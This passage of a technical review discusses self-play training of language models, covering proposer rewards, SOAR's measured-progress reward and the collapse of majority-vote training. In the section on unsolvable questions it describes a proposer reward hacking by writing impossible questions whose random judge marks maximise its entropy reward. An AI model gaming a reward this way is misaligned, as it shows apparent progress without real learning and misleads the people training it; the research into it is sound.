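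Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels are the main cause of the decline, because the smallest model started to decline with labels that were 70.6% accurate, while the largest still improved at 48.8%. They suggest the main cause is a loss of diversity from training on self-generated data. But the smallest model's first decline was only 0.2 points. The first clear drops came in cycles with label accuracies of 50.8%, 52.2% and 42.2%, from the smallest model to the largest. Given the sample sizes, these figures are consistent with all three models starting to decline clearly once about half the labels are wrong.

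Wilson and colleagues found that wrong votes do limited harm as long as the errors on different problems are unrelated. However, R-Zero's proposer gets the highest reward when the solver's majority answer has only half the votes, so training pushes it toward whatever kind of question divides the solver. If it finds one kind that reliably does so, the errors may well become related, though nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

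### Unsolvable questions and an untrained judge

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, watched a proposer's reward come apart from the quality of its questions during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer factual questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. The model had three roles. A proposer wrote questions with answers, a solver searched for the answers, and a judge marked each attempt right or wrong. The proposer's reward was the entropy of the judge's marks over several attempts. If a share $p$ of the marks are positive, that is

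$$r = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This has the same general shape as $p(1-p)$ and peaks at an even split. As a safeguard, a question entered the training set only if the judge also accepted the proposer's own answer often enough.

When Sun and colleagues left out the judge's training, the proposer wrote harder questions over the first two cycles and the solver learned to answer them. In the third cycle, the proposer began writing questions that were too hard or impossible. The judge could not reliably mark attempts at these, so its marks became close to random. Random marks split roughly evenly, which raised the proposer's reward. The solver learned nothing from these questions, and its test accuracy levelled off.

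In this case, the randomness came from the judge's grading, which had the same effect on the reward as questions with random answers would have. The evidence is mainly the reward and accuracy curves, so the claim that impossible questions led to random marks is partly interpretation, but it is consistent with what the formula would reward.

In a separate run that also trained the judge, this kind of reward hacking was much weaker and the solver kept improving for longer, though gains still tapered off after several cycles. Adding a small amount of real verification data in the third cycle, equal to 1% of an existing training set for search agents, raised test accuracy further. Sun and colleagues conclude that the judge's ability limits how much the solver can improve. The paper describes the judge's training signal partly as rule-based checking and partly in terms of the judge's earlier marks,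 so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement before the real data was added depended on outside information.

### How much the target matters

If the argument for a success rate of one half is right, a proposer that aims for that rate should produce a better solver than one that aims for rare successes. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested this by replacing Absolute Zero's reward of $1 - \bar r$ with R-Zero's $1 - 2\,|\bar r - 0.5|$. Python still supplied the answers, so errors from majority voting could not affect the result. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%, and the new reward had little effect on entropy.

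A difference of that size could be noise, and the test covers only one framework and small models. Still, if a success rate of one half were especially valuable, there should have been some gain. Chae and colleagues infer that R-Zero's results come mostly from its other components, which is consistent with the large effect of its repetition penalty.

They also looked at what Absolute Zero's training adds to the solver, using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Training improved pass@k for small $k$, while the untrained model did better for large $k$, though the difference at large $k$ wasn't statistically significant. Entropy fell during training, but more slowly when they froze the proposer. They argue that self-play can't produce solutions to which the original model gave zero probability. That is true of the reweighting they analyse, but a language model gives almost every text some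 probability, so the practical limit is whether a solution is likely enough to appear in the samples.

One argument for these methods is that they work better with better base models, but the evidence is mixed. Absolute Zero added 5.7 points to a 3B coding model, 10.2 to the 7B and 13.2 to the 14B, though Python checks every answer in that system. In R-Zero, the 4B model improved for three cycles while the 0.6B model peaked after one, but Qwen3-8B-Base gained less overall than the 4B model (5.1 points against 7.4). Training the proposer also helped less at 8B. Questions from an untrained proposer brought that model to 52.1, and training the proposer added only 1.6 points.

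## The case for rewarding measured progress on real problems

Schmidhuber suggested rewarding learning progress. A proposer rewarded this way would gain nothing from coin-flip questions, but measuring progress on each question separately takes too many attempts. Sundaram and colleagues instead measure it once for a whole set of questions. Their proposer writes the set, a copy of the solver trains on it, and the proposer is rewarded by the change in the solver's accuracy on real competition problems with known answers.

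SOAR (Self-Optimization via Asymmetric RL) is designed for problems that a model fails so consistently that training on them directly doesn't help. It is based on the hypothesis that a model can write useful practice for problems it can't solve. For example, a model that fails a hard calculus problem has probably seen plenty of exercises on the chain rule and could write more.

### The two loops

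The proposer and the solver start as copies of the same model. Let $\theta$ be the solver's parameters, $\phi$ the proposer's, and $\theta'(\mathcal{X})$ the solver's parameters after training on a set of questions $\mathcal{X}$. The aim is

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{X} \sim \pi_\phi}\big[\text{Acc}\big(\theta'(\mathcal{X})\big)\big]$$

where Acc is accuracy on the hard problems. Each evaluation of this objective contains a training run, so SOAR needs one loop inside another.

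In the outer loop, the proposer writes 256 question-answer pairs, which SOAR divides into four sets of 64. The prompt suggests some areas of mathematics but includes no example problems. In early trials, proposers given examples often copied them. SOAR doesn't check whether the proposer's answers are right, and discards only the outputs it can't parse.

Discarding unparseable outputs doesn't distort the proposer's training here. Both loops use RLOO, a relative of GRPO in which each item's baseline is the mean reward of the other items in its group, so the advantages in a group sum to zero. Discarding outputs scales up the probabilities of all the remaining ones by the same factor, and that factor cancels because of the zero sum.

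In the inner loop, a copy of the solver trains on one set for 10 updates and then attempts 64 hard problems, which SOAR draws afresh at each outer step. Four copies train separately on each set, because two solvers can turn out differently after the same lessons. The reward for set $\mathcal{X}_k$ is their average improvement:

$$R(\mathcal{X}_k) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\Big[\text{Acc}\big(\theta'_{k,j}, Q\big) - \text{Acc}\big(\theta, Q\big)\Big]$$

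Here $Q$ is the batch of 64 hard problems, $\theta$ is the solver before the inner loop, and $\theta'_{k,j}$ is the $j$-th copy trained on the set. Accuracy is the fraction of greedy answers that are correct. All 64 pairs in a set receive the same reward. The hard problems never appear in the proposer's prompt, so the proposer learns about them only through this reward.

SOAR normally discards the trained copies and starts the next step from the same solver. If it always did so, the proposer would only learn to teach the original solver. So when the average reward over the last three steps exceeds 0.01, SOAR promotes a trained solver to be the new baseline, which later sets have to improve on. It takes the set with the highest reward and promotes the solver with the median reward among the four trained on it. SOAR also saves this set, and the sets saved over a run are its *promotion questions*.

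A threshold of 0.01 is low. On 64 problems it is 0.64 of a problem, so the average trained copy can meet it by gaining less than one problem. But three steps involve 48 trained copies, which together must give about 31 more correct answers than the baseline would. No run had more than four promotions.

In one run on HARP, a collection of competition problems, the reward oscillated, then rose between steps 18 and 27 and triggered a promotion. It then fell, because the old questions helped the improved solver less, and rose again between steps 80 and 86. Unlike a majority-vote reward, SOAR's reward falls after every promotion unless the proposer finds questions that produce further gains.

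### Why most methods use a proxy

The obvious way to solve a nested problem like this is to differentiate through the inner training run, tracing each question's effect through every update the solver makes, but this quickly becomes impractical for language models. SOAR avoids it by treating the inner loop as a black box that returns a score, but it still has to run that loop. It trains four copies of the solver on each of four question sets, which makes 16 trainings per outer step and 3,200 over a run of 200 steps. Each run took between 48 and 60 hours on 32 high-end GPUs. A learnability reward needs only the solver's attempts at the proposed questions, and Sundaram and colleagues acknowledge that this practical advantage is part of why other groups use proxies.

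*CompassPlay* (2026) gives a third-party estimate of the compute needed to measure progress. Its reimplementation of SOAR for a 7B coding model took 109 GPU-hours for 20 outer steps, while 200 steps of its own method, which uses a substitute for measured progress, took 95. The comparison is rough because no public code for SOAR was available and the reimplementation differed from the original method.

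The reward also provides little information for the compute it takes. In the reimplementation, the 256 candidate questions at each step had only two to four distinct reward values among them. A useless question in a good set earns the same reward as the question that led to the improvement, so the proposer can distinguish them only over many steps.

Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) add in *GASP* that the reward can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard. If none of the trained copies solves any of the 64 problems, every set earns zero and the proposer learns nothing, just as a solver learns nothing when all its attempts at a problem earn the same reward.

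### Practice for problems the model always fails

Sundaram and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer problems from MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench 128 times each, and kept the problems it never got right. This left 719 from MATH, 1,428 from HARP and 316 from OlympiadBench, which they split evenly into training and test sets. They ran SOAR on MATH and on HARP, and held out OlympiadBench to test whether the proposer's questions help with problems it had no feedback on.

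The MATH problems came from the benchmark's official test set. The model solved 60% of the official training problems but only 37% of the test problems, which suggested that it had seen some of the training problems before.

Some problems pass such a filter by luck. If the model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, it has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 new attempts. Sundaram and colleagues explain that this is why the untrained model's pass@32 on these problems starts above zero.

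To test a set of generated questions, Sundaram and colleagues trained a fresh solver on those questions and the real hard problems in the training half. For MATH, the solver trained on the generated questions for 64 steps and then moved to the hard problems. For the other two benchmarks, it trained on a mixture of both throughout. They chose these schedules using the baselines, to avoid favouring SOAR.

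The table gives pass@32 on the test halves, with the standard deviation across runs. Every row after the first includes training on the real hard problems. In each OlympiadBench pair, the first figure comes from a proposer trained on MATH and the second from one trained on HARP.

| Training data | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 6.4 ± 0.0 | 5.8 ± 1.0 |
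| Hard problems only | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 | 6.9 ± 2.7 |
| With questions from learnability proposers | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 | 9.1 ± 5.2 |
| With questions from SOAR proposers | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 | 9.0 ± 4.0 / 11.1 ± 2.9 |
| With SOAR's promotion questions | 18.9 ± 5.3 | 12.3 ± 2.0 | 10.6 ± 2.7 / 12.0 ± 3.0 |
| With 128 real MATH questions | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 | 14.6 ± 1.4 |
| With 6,750 real MATH questions | 22.0 ± 2.4 | 16.2 ± 0.4 | 13.1 ± 0.9 |

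Adding the promotion questions raised pass@32 by 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 on HARP (4.1 using the table's rounded figures), compared with training on the hard problems alone. The promoted solvers, which had trained only on generated questions, did nearly as well, with 18.1% on MATH and 11.8% on HARP. Single attempts still almost always failed, with pass@1 going from 0.5% to 1.7% on MATH and from 0.4% to 0.7% on HARP.

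When Sundaram and colleagues gave direct training four times as many rollouts per problem on MATH, pass@32 rose by only 2.8 points, to 12.4%. This doesn't rule out that direct training could catch up with more computation, because a SOAR run uses 16 to 20 times as many GPU-hours as one ordinary training run, and results with the extra rollouts varied widely (standard deviation 7.4 points). But training for longer doesn't look promising, because direct training's test scores fell late in the run.

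Where ordinary problems exist, using them takes much less work than SOAR. On MATH, 128 questions picked at random from the official training set helped somewhat more than SOAR's questions, and on HARP they helped about as much. The practical case for SOAR is therefore limited to subjects where easier problems aren't available. SOAR is more interesting as evidence about what models can do. Training made the proposer better at writing useful questions, but when Sundaram and colleagues gave it the hard test problems, it solved no more than the untrained model did.

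### Progress against learnability

The main evidence that the reward matters is a control experiment. Sundaram and colleagues trained three more proposers with the same procedure and settings, but replaced measured progress with the difficulty reward from Absolute Zero, averaged over each set of 64 questions. They then sampled 128 questions from each proposer and trained two or three fresh solvers on them.

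The fair comparison is with questions sampled in the same way from SOAR's trained proposers, four for each benchmark, because the promotion questions were already selected from runs that achieved several promotions. SOAR's proposers led this comparison by 5.0 points on MATH and 1.6 on HARP.

The SOAR proposers were much more consistent than the learnability proposers, which the averages don't show. Solvers taught by different SOAR proposers had similar learning curves. Of the three learnability proposers, some taught very well, but one caused its solvers to collapse on all three benchmarks, with little or no progress on the hard problems.

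#### Variety and correct answers

The learnability proposers also wrote much less varied questions. Sundaram and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a collection effectively contains. To compute it, one builds a table of the similarity between every pair of questions, with 1 for identical questions, and divides it by the number of questions. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, then

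$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 if all 128 questions are identical and 128 if they have nothing in common. It is 2 if they form two unrelated groups of 64 each, with identical questions within each group. The similarities between questions here came from Qwen3-8B embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.

The next table gives the Vendi scores and an assessment of the questions by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A question counts as well-posed if it is complete and solvable, and as correct if the proposer's answer is also right.

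| Source of the questions | Vendi score | Well-posed | Correct | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained proposer | 34.9 | 53.6% | 23.2% | 42.4% |
| Learnability proposers | 10.8 | 63.5% | 55.5% | 33.6% |
| SOAR proposers | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) | 70.0% | 36.5% | 21.3% |
| SOAR's promotion questions | 28.3 | 64.6% | 32.8% | 31.3% |

(For the promotion questions, the paper's text gives a Vendi score of 31.75 instead, which would not change the picture.)

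Training on learnability removed about 70% of the untrained proposer's variety, and the variety shrank as the reward rose. Training on measured progress preserved nearly all of the variety without an explicit bonus for it. This is probably because the solver learns less from 64 versions of one question than from 64 different questions, so a repetitive set earns a lower reward. The difficulty reward does not discourage repetition in this way, which is why R-Zero needed its repetition penalty.

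More surprisingly, only 32.8% of the promotion questions had correct answers, compared with 55.5% of the questions from the learnability proposers, even though the promotion questions were more useful for training. The difficulty reward probably explains the higher figure. That reward is zero if the solver never produces the stored answer, and a solver will seldom make the same arithmetic mistake as the proposer. SOAR's reward doesn't filter out wrong answers in this way.

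Some of the questions are strange. In Sundaram's later slides, *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, one example from a HARP run asks for the value of $x$ in $f(x) = (x^2+1)/(x-1)$, which has no definite answer, and lists the answer as 2. Another asks for the roots of $x^3 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6$ and correctly lists 1, 2 and 3.

Questions with wrong stored answers may help partly because of how SOAR grades the solver. The solver earns 120 points for the stored answer, 10 or 20 for a different answer in the required box, and none for an answer without a box, so these questions can still teach it to box its answers. But the hard problems offer the same points for boxing an answer, so this can't fully explain a gain over training on them alone.

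Sundaram and colleagues conclude that when a model is stuck, the structure of a question matters more than whether its answer is correct. Their evidence is only correlational, because the question sets also differ in variety, subject and difficulty. A direct test would be to correct the answers in one set and train new solvers on it. If correct answers also helped, the promotion questions would be good questions that could still be improved.

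### How much the comparison can carry

Chance could explain much of SOAR's lead over learnability, because the comparison includes only three learnability proposers. If we treat each proposer as one observation, that lead is about one standard error on both MATH and HARP. By the same rough calculation, SOAR's lead over training on the hard problems alone is more than four standard errors on MATH and about three on HARP. The evidence that self-written questions can help a stuck model is therefore much stronger than the evidence that measured progress beats learnability.

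The collapse also happened only once. Sundaram and colleagues trained eight SOAR proposers and three learnability proposers. If both kinds were equally likely to collapse, a single collapse would occur in a learnability proposer 27% of the time. The loss of variety is stronger evidence, because the gap in Vendi scores is large and the decline shows up during training. Sundaram and colleagues openly discuss the learnability proposers that taught well. They argue that learnability is unreliable, not that it always fails, but three proposers are too few to show how often it fails with much precision.

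The control was also a fairly weak version of the methods it represents. Sundaram and colleagues tuned the learning rate and set size for SOAR and reused them for the control. They averaged the difficulty reward over 64 questions to make the two procedures match, but this discarded the per-question scores, one of the practical advantages of a learnability reward. The control had no repetition penalty. With 32 attempts per question, the formula gives its highest average reward at a success rate of about 11%, so the comparison is weak evidence about methods that aim for a 50% success rate.

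The control may also have differed from SOAR in whether the solver was promoted. The paper doesn't mention promotion when it describes the learnability reward, and if the control's solver never improved, its proposers had less reason to change their questions. SOAR itself did worse without promotion. The fairest test of the reward alone would compare SOAR without promotion to the control, but the paper shows that version only as learning curves and doesn't discuss how the two compare.

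In the abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Sundaram and colleagues narrowed their claim. In the February version, they had written that grounded rewards outperform the "intrinsic reward schemes" of earlier self-play. They now claim only that grounded rewards outperform intrinsic *learnability* rewards, which fits the experiment better because they tested no proposer rewarded for agreement or confidence.

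#### Measured progress can fail too

One of the paper's variations shows that results depend heavily on details other than the reward. Sundaram and colleagues trained four proposers that were still rewarded for measured progress but wrote the question in response to one prompt and the answer in response to a second. With the usual sets of 64, these proposers' questions gave a pass@32 between 8.0% and 9.4% on MATH, depending on how many questions the solver received. Sets of 32 did a little better, at around 11%. Training on the hard problems alone gave 9.6%, and questions from the learnability proposers gave 14.1%.

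So measuring progress doesn't guarantee a good proposer. But here the progress reward stopped rising early and no run got past one promotion, so anyone watching would have known that training wasn't working. The learnability reward climbed smoothly in all three control runs, including the one whose questions later made solvers collapse. I think this is a better argument for measured progress than the difference in average scores.

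#### Labels that the control never had

SOAR's proposer receives four scores per step, or up to 800 over a run, and each depends on the reference answers to real hard problems. The solvers for SOAR and for the learnability proposers later train on the same labelled problems, but only SOAR's proposers get feedback about those problems while learning to write questions. The experiment therefore changes both whether proposers are rewarded for progress and whether they receive outside information.

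The paper doesn't separate these. Doing so would require a proposer that has some information about the target problems but still receives a difficulty reward, and Jana and colleagues built one for programming. They collected 146 problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had failed to solve in 100 attempts each, even after ordinary reinforcement learning. Their proposer is given one of these problems and writes an easier variant, then writes a harder version of that variant without access to the original. It receives a learnability reward at both stages.

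This raised pass@20 on LiveCodeBench by 2.5% over Absolute Zero, which uses no target problems, and the solver learned to solve some of the 146 problems that all the baselines had failed. Information about the target can evidently help without a reward for progress. Jana and colleagues also rejected questions that were too similar to earlier ones, so the gain may not come entirely from the targets. Their experiment and SOAR use different models and subjects, and nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same target problems.

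Some of SOAR's advantage may come from giving the proposer indirect information about the kind of mathematics the solver will face. This confound matters for the general claim that progress is the right thing to reward, but hardly matters to someone who only wants a better solver, since the labels are available to use.

#### One small model

All the results in the paper come from a single model with 3 billion parameters. Sundaram and colleagues acknowledge this and present the work as a proof of concept. Sundaram reports in the slides that some new results with 8B models show the same trends, but gives no figures. A larger model might write better questions from the start, so training the proposer could add less, as it did in R-Zero. On HARP and MATH, the untrained 3B proposer already produced some question sets that were as useful for teaching as SOAR's, and training the proposer mainly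 made such sets more common.

#### Progress on which problems?

Improvement on a fixed set of problems is itself a proxy for general improvement. The MATH training half contains 359 problems, so over 200 steps each one counted toward the reward about 36 times. A proposer could learn to favour questions that help with those problems and little else.

The paper answers this objection better than most of the others. The solvers improved on test problems that were not used in the reward, and the promotion questions also helped on OlympiadBench. But transfer was weaker for questions sampled from the trained proposers. On OlympiadBench, the proposers trained on MATH scored 9.0%, compared with 9.1% for the learnability proposers. Those trained on HARP scored 11.1%, a lead of two points, or about three of the 158 test problems.

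The reward also depends only on the solver's accuracy on the hard problems after 10 updates, or slightly more following a promotion. The proposer therefore gets no reward for a question whose benefit appears only after longer training. It would still receive a positive reward for a set of questions that improved the solver's accuracy on the hard problems but made it worse at easier mathematics or at programming. Sundaram and colleagues report solver accuracy only on the hard subsets, so their results don't show whether this happened.

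## Whether collapse can be prevented

Rewarding measured progress requires hard problems with known answers. Anyone without such problems has to rely on intrinsic rewards and needs to know how long training can run before it does harm. He et al. conclude that collapse is inherent in these rewards, because they saw it under nearly every setting they tried. Later studies have identified conditions under which training stays stable and proposed several ways to keep it stable.

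Two of the failures described so far are *lock-in*, in which the model settles on one answer to each problem, and *one-answer collapse*, in which it gives the same answer to every problem. Some remedies prevent only one of them.

### What tuning changes

He et al. tuned five intrinsic rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, changing one setting at a time. Most runs lasted one pass over the DAPO dataset, about 270 steps.

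With majority voting, He and colleagues found that low sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 made the accuracy of the vote unstable. A temperature of 1.2 kept training stable for longer but lowered the best score, so they settled on 1.0. The number of rollouts mattered more. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 with 16, but it lasted the whole pass through the data with eight or fewer. They suggest that although more rollouts make the vote more reliable, they also push the model harder toward the majority answer.

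The way each batch was divided into updates had the largest effect. Training was most stable with a single update on all 64 problems, though it still collapsed at around 1,000 steps. With a separate update for each problem, it collapsed within 20 steps. The paper attributes this faster collapse to outdated rewards, since the model keeps changing while the votes stay the same. However, 20 of these steps contain 1,280 updates, more than the roughly 1,000 that the most stable run made before collapsing. Much of the difference may therefore come from the larger number of updates.

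The entropy rewards and the answer-probability reward also collapsed sooner with more rollouts or smaller updates, and a temperature of 1.2 delayed their collapse. Self-certainty was a partial exception, because the number of rollouts and the size of the updates made little difference to it. In the runs that varied the number of rollouts, the model neither collapsed nor improved much.

These settings mostly control how fast the model changes. Apart from the KL penalty, which was too weak to matter, none of them changes which policy earns the highest reward. Under majority voting, giving the same answer to every problem still earns the maximum reward. The experiments therefore show that tuning these settings doesn't prevent collapse, but not that changing the reward would also fail to prevent it.

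#### Using collapse as a test

Settings that speed up collapse can be useful for choosing a model. He and colleagues compared seven models and found that those that collapsed later gained more from training on true answers. They therefore propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict this gain, which they measured on AIME 2024 after one pass over DAPO. The collapse step predicted the gain better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did.

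With one update per problem, the seven models took a total of 662 steps to collapse. He and colleagues estimate that this used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion to train all seven on the true answers. But seven models is a small sample, and they fall into two clusters. Three collapsed by step 22, while the other four lasted at least 112 steps. The correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these clusters.

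The paper also says this test needs no labels, but it defines collapse by reward accuracy, which can't be measured without the true answers. A label-free version could track how many problems receive the same final answer, but someone would have to check that it predicts equally well.

### Why small training sets are safer

The number of training problems made a clearer difference than any of the tuned settings. He et al. trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO containing between 32 and 16,384 problems, each for 600 steps with majority voting. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the majority-vote reward kept rising while the true reward fell. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems under three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

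Repetition can't be the cause. Each step used 32 problems, so training repeated every problem in the smallest subset 600 times and used each problem in the largest about once.

He and colleagues think that small training sets cause local overfitting, in which the model changes its answers to particular problems without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A factor of two seems small for such different outcomes. Another probable reason is that small sets stop providing a training signal sooner, since unanimous rollouts provide none. With 32 problems, the rollouts quickly became almost unanimous, and the model's accuracy on those problems stayed high.

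This makes majority voting well suited to test-time training, because test sets are usually small. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 without their answers, accuracy on those problems rose and then levelled off, and scores on AIME 2024 also improved. Training on all of DAPO led to the usual rise and fall in accuracy. The safe size for a training set probably depends on the model, since Zuo and colleagues obtained large gains from training other models on the 500 problems of MATH-500.

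"Safe" here only means accuracy doesn't crash. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was wrong, its scores improved elsewhere, but it ended up consistently giving wrong answers to the training problems. In test-time training, those are the problems the user wants solved.

### A push that all problems share

The sharpening theorem applies to one problem at a time, so it can't explain why the number of problems matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on parameters that affect many problems at once. For example, a model might have a general tendency to answer 0. Each problem can strengthen this tendency a little, which then changes the votes on all the other problems.

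#### The drift on one problem

Take a problem with two possible answers, + and −. Let $p$ be the probability of + and let $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be its logit, which is 0 when the answers are equally likely. The model samples three answers and rewards those that match the majority.

If all three agree, every advantage is zero. If two are + and one is −, the mean reward is 2/3, so each + has an advantage of 1/3 and the − has an advantage of −2/3. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for + and $-p$ for −. The average update is then

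$$\frac{1}{3}\Big[2\cdot\tfrac13(1-p) + \tfrac23\,p\Big] = \frac{2}{9}$$

If two are − and one is +, the update is $-2/9$. These splits have probabilities $3p^2(1-p)$ and $3p(1-p)^2$, so the expected update is

$$\frac29\Big[3p^2(1-p) - 3p(1-p)^2\Big] = \frac23\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Ding mostly works without a baseline, which changes only the constant in front, and calls the result the drift:

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

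The drift is positive when + is the more likely answer and negative when − is, so training reinforces whichever answer the model already favours. The drift is weak when the answers are nearly tied, because the votes then split almost evenly, and also when the model is almost certain. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives $6p^2 - 6p + 1 = 0$. The drift therefore peaks at $p \approx 0.79$, or a logit of $z^* \approx 1.32$, where it equals $F^* = 1/(6\sqrt3) \approx 0.096$.

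#### The race between sharpening and the shared push

Now suppose there are $N$ problems, and the logit of each is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, $v$ affects them all, and the coupling $\lambda$ sets how strongly. With learning rate $\eta$, the average change in each logit per update is

$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle$$

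where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average drift over all the problems. The first term moves each problem toward its own favourite answer. It shrinks as $N$ grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term moves every problem in the same direction, and it doesn't shrink, because all the problems contribute to it.

If half the problems lean toward + with a logit of 0.5 and the other half lean toward − with a logit of −0.5, their drifts cancel and $\langle F\rangle = 0$, but this balance is unstable. If sampling noise raises every logit by 0.1, the two groups move to 0.6 and −0.4. Their drifts become 0.067 and −0.047, which average to about 0.010, so the next update pushes all the problems further toward +.

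The opposite happens on problems where the model is already confident. If the logits start at 2 and −2, the same disturbance moves them to 2.1 and −1.9, and the average drift is about −0.004, which reduces the disturbance. In general, a common push grows while the logits are below 1.32 in size and fades above that.

The outcome depends on how long the problems stay undecided. Let $a$ be the size of their logits and $w$ a small common push. The two change at the rates

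$$\dot a = \frac{\eta}{N}F(a), \qquad \dot w = \eta\lambda^2 F'(a)\,w$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and the learning rate. Integrating from the starting logit $a_0$ to $z^*$ then gives the total growth of the push:

$$\Lambda = \ln\frac{w_{\text{end}}}{w_{\text{start}}} = \lambda^2 N \int_{a_0}^{z^*}\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}\,da = \lambda^2 N\,\ln\frac{F^*}{F(a_0)}$$

More problems mean slower sharpening, which gives the push more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, where sampling noise supplies the initial push, half the runs collapsed when $\Lambda$ was about 2.6, or about 13-fold growth. The critical number of problems is therefore

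$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a_0)]}$$

With a coupling of 0.1, this gives:

| Starting logit | Probability of the favoured answer | Drift $F(a_0)$ | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.025 | about 190 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.058 | about 506 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.091 | about 4,500 |
| 1.32 or more | 79% or more | – | no collapse at any size |

For a starting logit of 0.5, the simulations gave 536, close to the formula's value. Above the critical size, the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of guessing. When the starting logits were above 1.32, no answers changed, even in runs ten times as long.

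This is a toy model, with two answers per problem and a single shared parameter of fixed strength. The critical size of 506 follows from a coupling of 0.1 that nobody has measured in a language model, and doubling the coupling would cut the critical size to about 126. Its closeness to the range in which He and colleagues saw training become unstable may therefore be a coincidence.

The model explains why uncertain base models collapse sooner than confident fine-tuned ones, but it fits less well with the effect of rollouts. In Ding's simulations, larger rollout groups raised the critical size, from 548 with three rollouts to 1,557 with 16, while He and colleagues found that larger groups made collapse happen sooner. Both could be true if DAPO's 17,000 problems are far above the critical size for small and large groups alike. Larger groups would then only speed up a collapse that was going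 to happen anyway.

#### A test in a small network

Ding tested the explanation on a small Transformer that had to judge whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. It trained on labelled examples until it was between 82% and 92% accurate, and then on its own majority votes.

The ordinary network could develop a general preference for "yes" or "no". One of its starting models collapsed in none of six runs with 16 training problems and in all six with 512 or more. In another version, Ding ran the network on the original digits and again with the two halves swapped, then subtracted the second output from the first, which cancels any preference that doesn't depend on the digits. This version never collapsed in 168 runs, with up to 2,048 training problems. When Ding added a strong shared preference back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

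These experiments are good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, but predicting collapse was much harder. Before training, Ding measured the network's *kernel*, which records how much an update on one problem changes the answer to another, and used it to simulate each run. Ding then forecast whether most runs would collapse for each of 154 combinations of network and training-set size. The forecasts were right for 71% of the combinations, slightly below the 73% that would have been right if every forecast had been collapse.

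The simulation missed 43 collapses and predicted one that did not happen. For one confident network, the theory predicted essentially no growth of the shared push, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The forecasts still ranked the runs by risk fairly well, mostly because they identified the networks with no shared direction. The simulation missed collapses partly because the kernel changes as the network learns. But the kernel changed little in the ordinary networks, so these must have had other weaknesses that the forecast left out.

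#### When wrong votes cancel

Wilson and colleagues found that errors in majority votes are nearly unrelated across problems and largely cancel within a batch. The drifts in Ding's model also cancel at the start, so this finding does not rule out a collapse that problems bring about together. Whether one occurs depends on whether the cancellation lasts.

The protection against collapse lasts as long as different problems continue to have different wrong answers, which Wilson and colleagues checked over the first 20 steps. It breaks down if many problems are still undecided, an update can move them all toward the same answer, and the model recomputes its votes often enough for a small imbalance to reinforce itself. Once the same stock answer starts winning votes on many problems, their errors become related. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, errors did align slightly from one step to the next,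 which could be the beginning of this process, but the runs were too short to tell.

### How early each answer locks in

Even if no stock answer takes over, training settles each problem on one answer. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out which answer that is likely to be. They trained three Qwen and Llama models with majority voting on ten-option multiple-choice questions. Each answer was a single letter, so they could calculate its probability exactly. They counted a question as locked in when one letter reached 95% probability. In the runs where they continued training for 300 steps, the answer never changed on any of the 1,792 locked questions.

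When two answers start close together, a few early votes can decide between them. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable logit, the probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here $\zeta_0$ is the starting gap between the two logits, $\eta$ is the effective step size, $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, with a step size of 0.02, the initial runner-up wins 30% of the time. A step size a quarter as large would double the fraction in the formula and lower the runner-up's chance of winning to about 15%. A smaller step size therefore makes the answer that starts ahead more likely to win, whether or not it is correct.

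In a real network, updates to the other answers also shift the gap between the two leading answers and can favour the runner-up. Hwang and colleagues accounted for this by measuring each model's kernel before training and simulating how the answers would compete. Their simulations predicted the winning answers better than a logistic regression fitted to the actual outcomes. The answer that started in the lead won 83% of the time when each question was trained separately, but only 68% when 64 questions shared the same trainable parameters, close to the 67% that the simulation had predicted.

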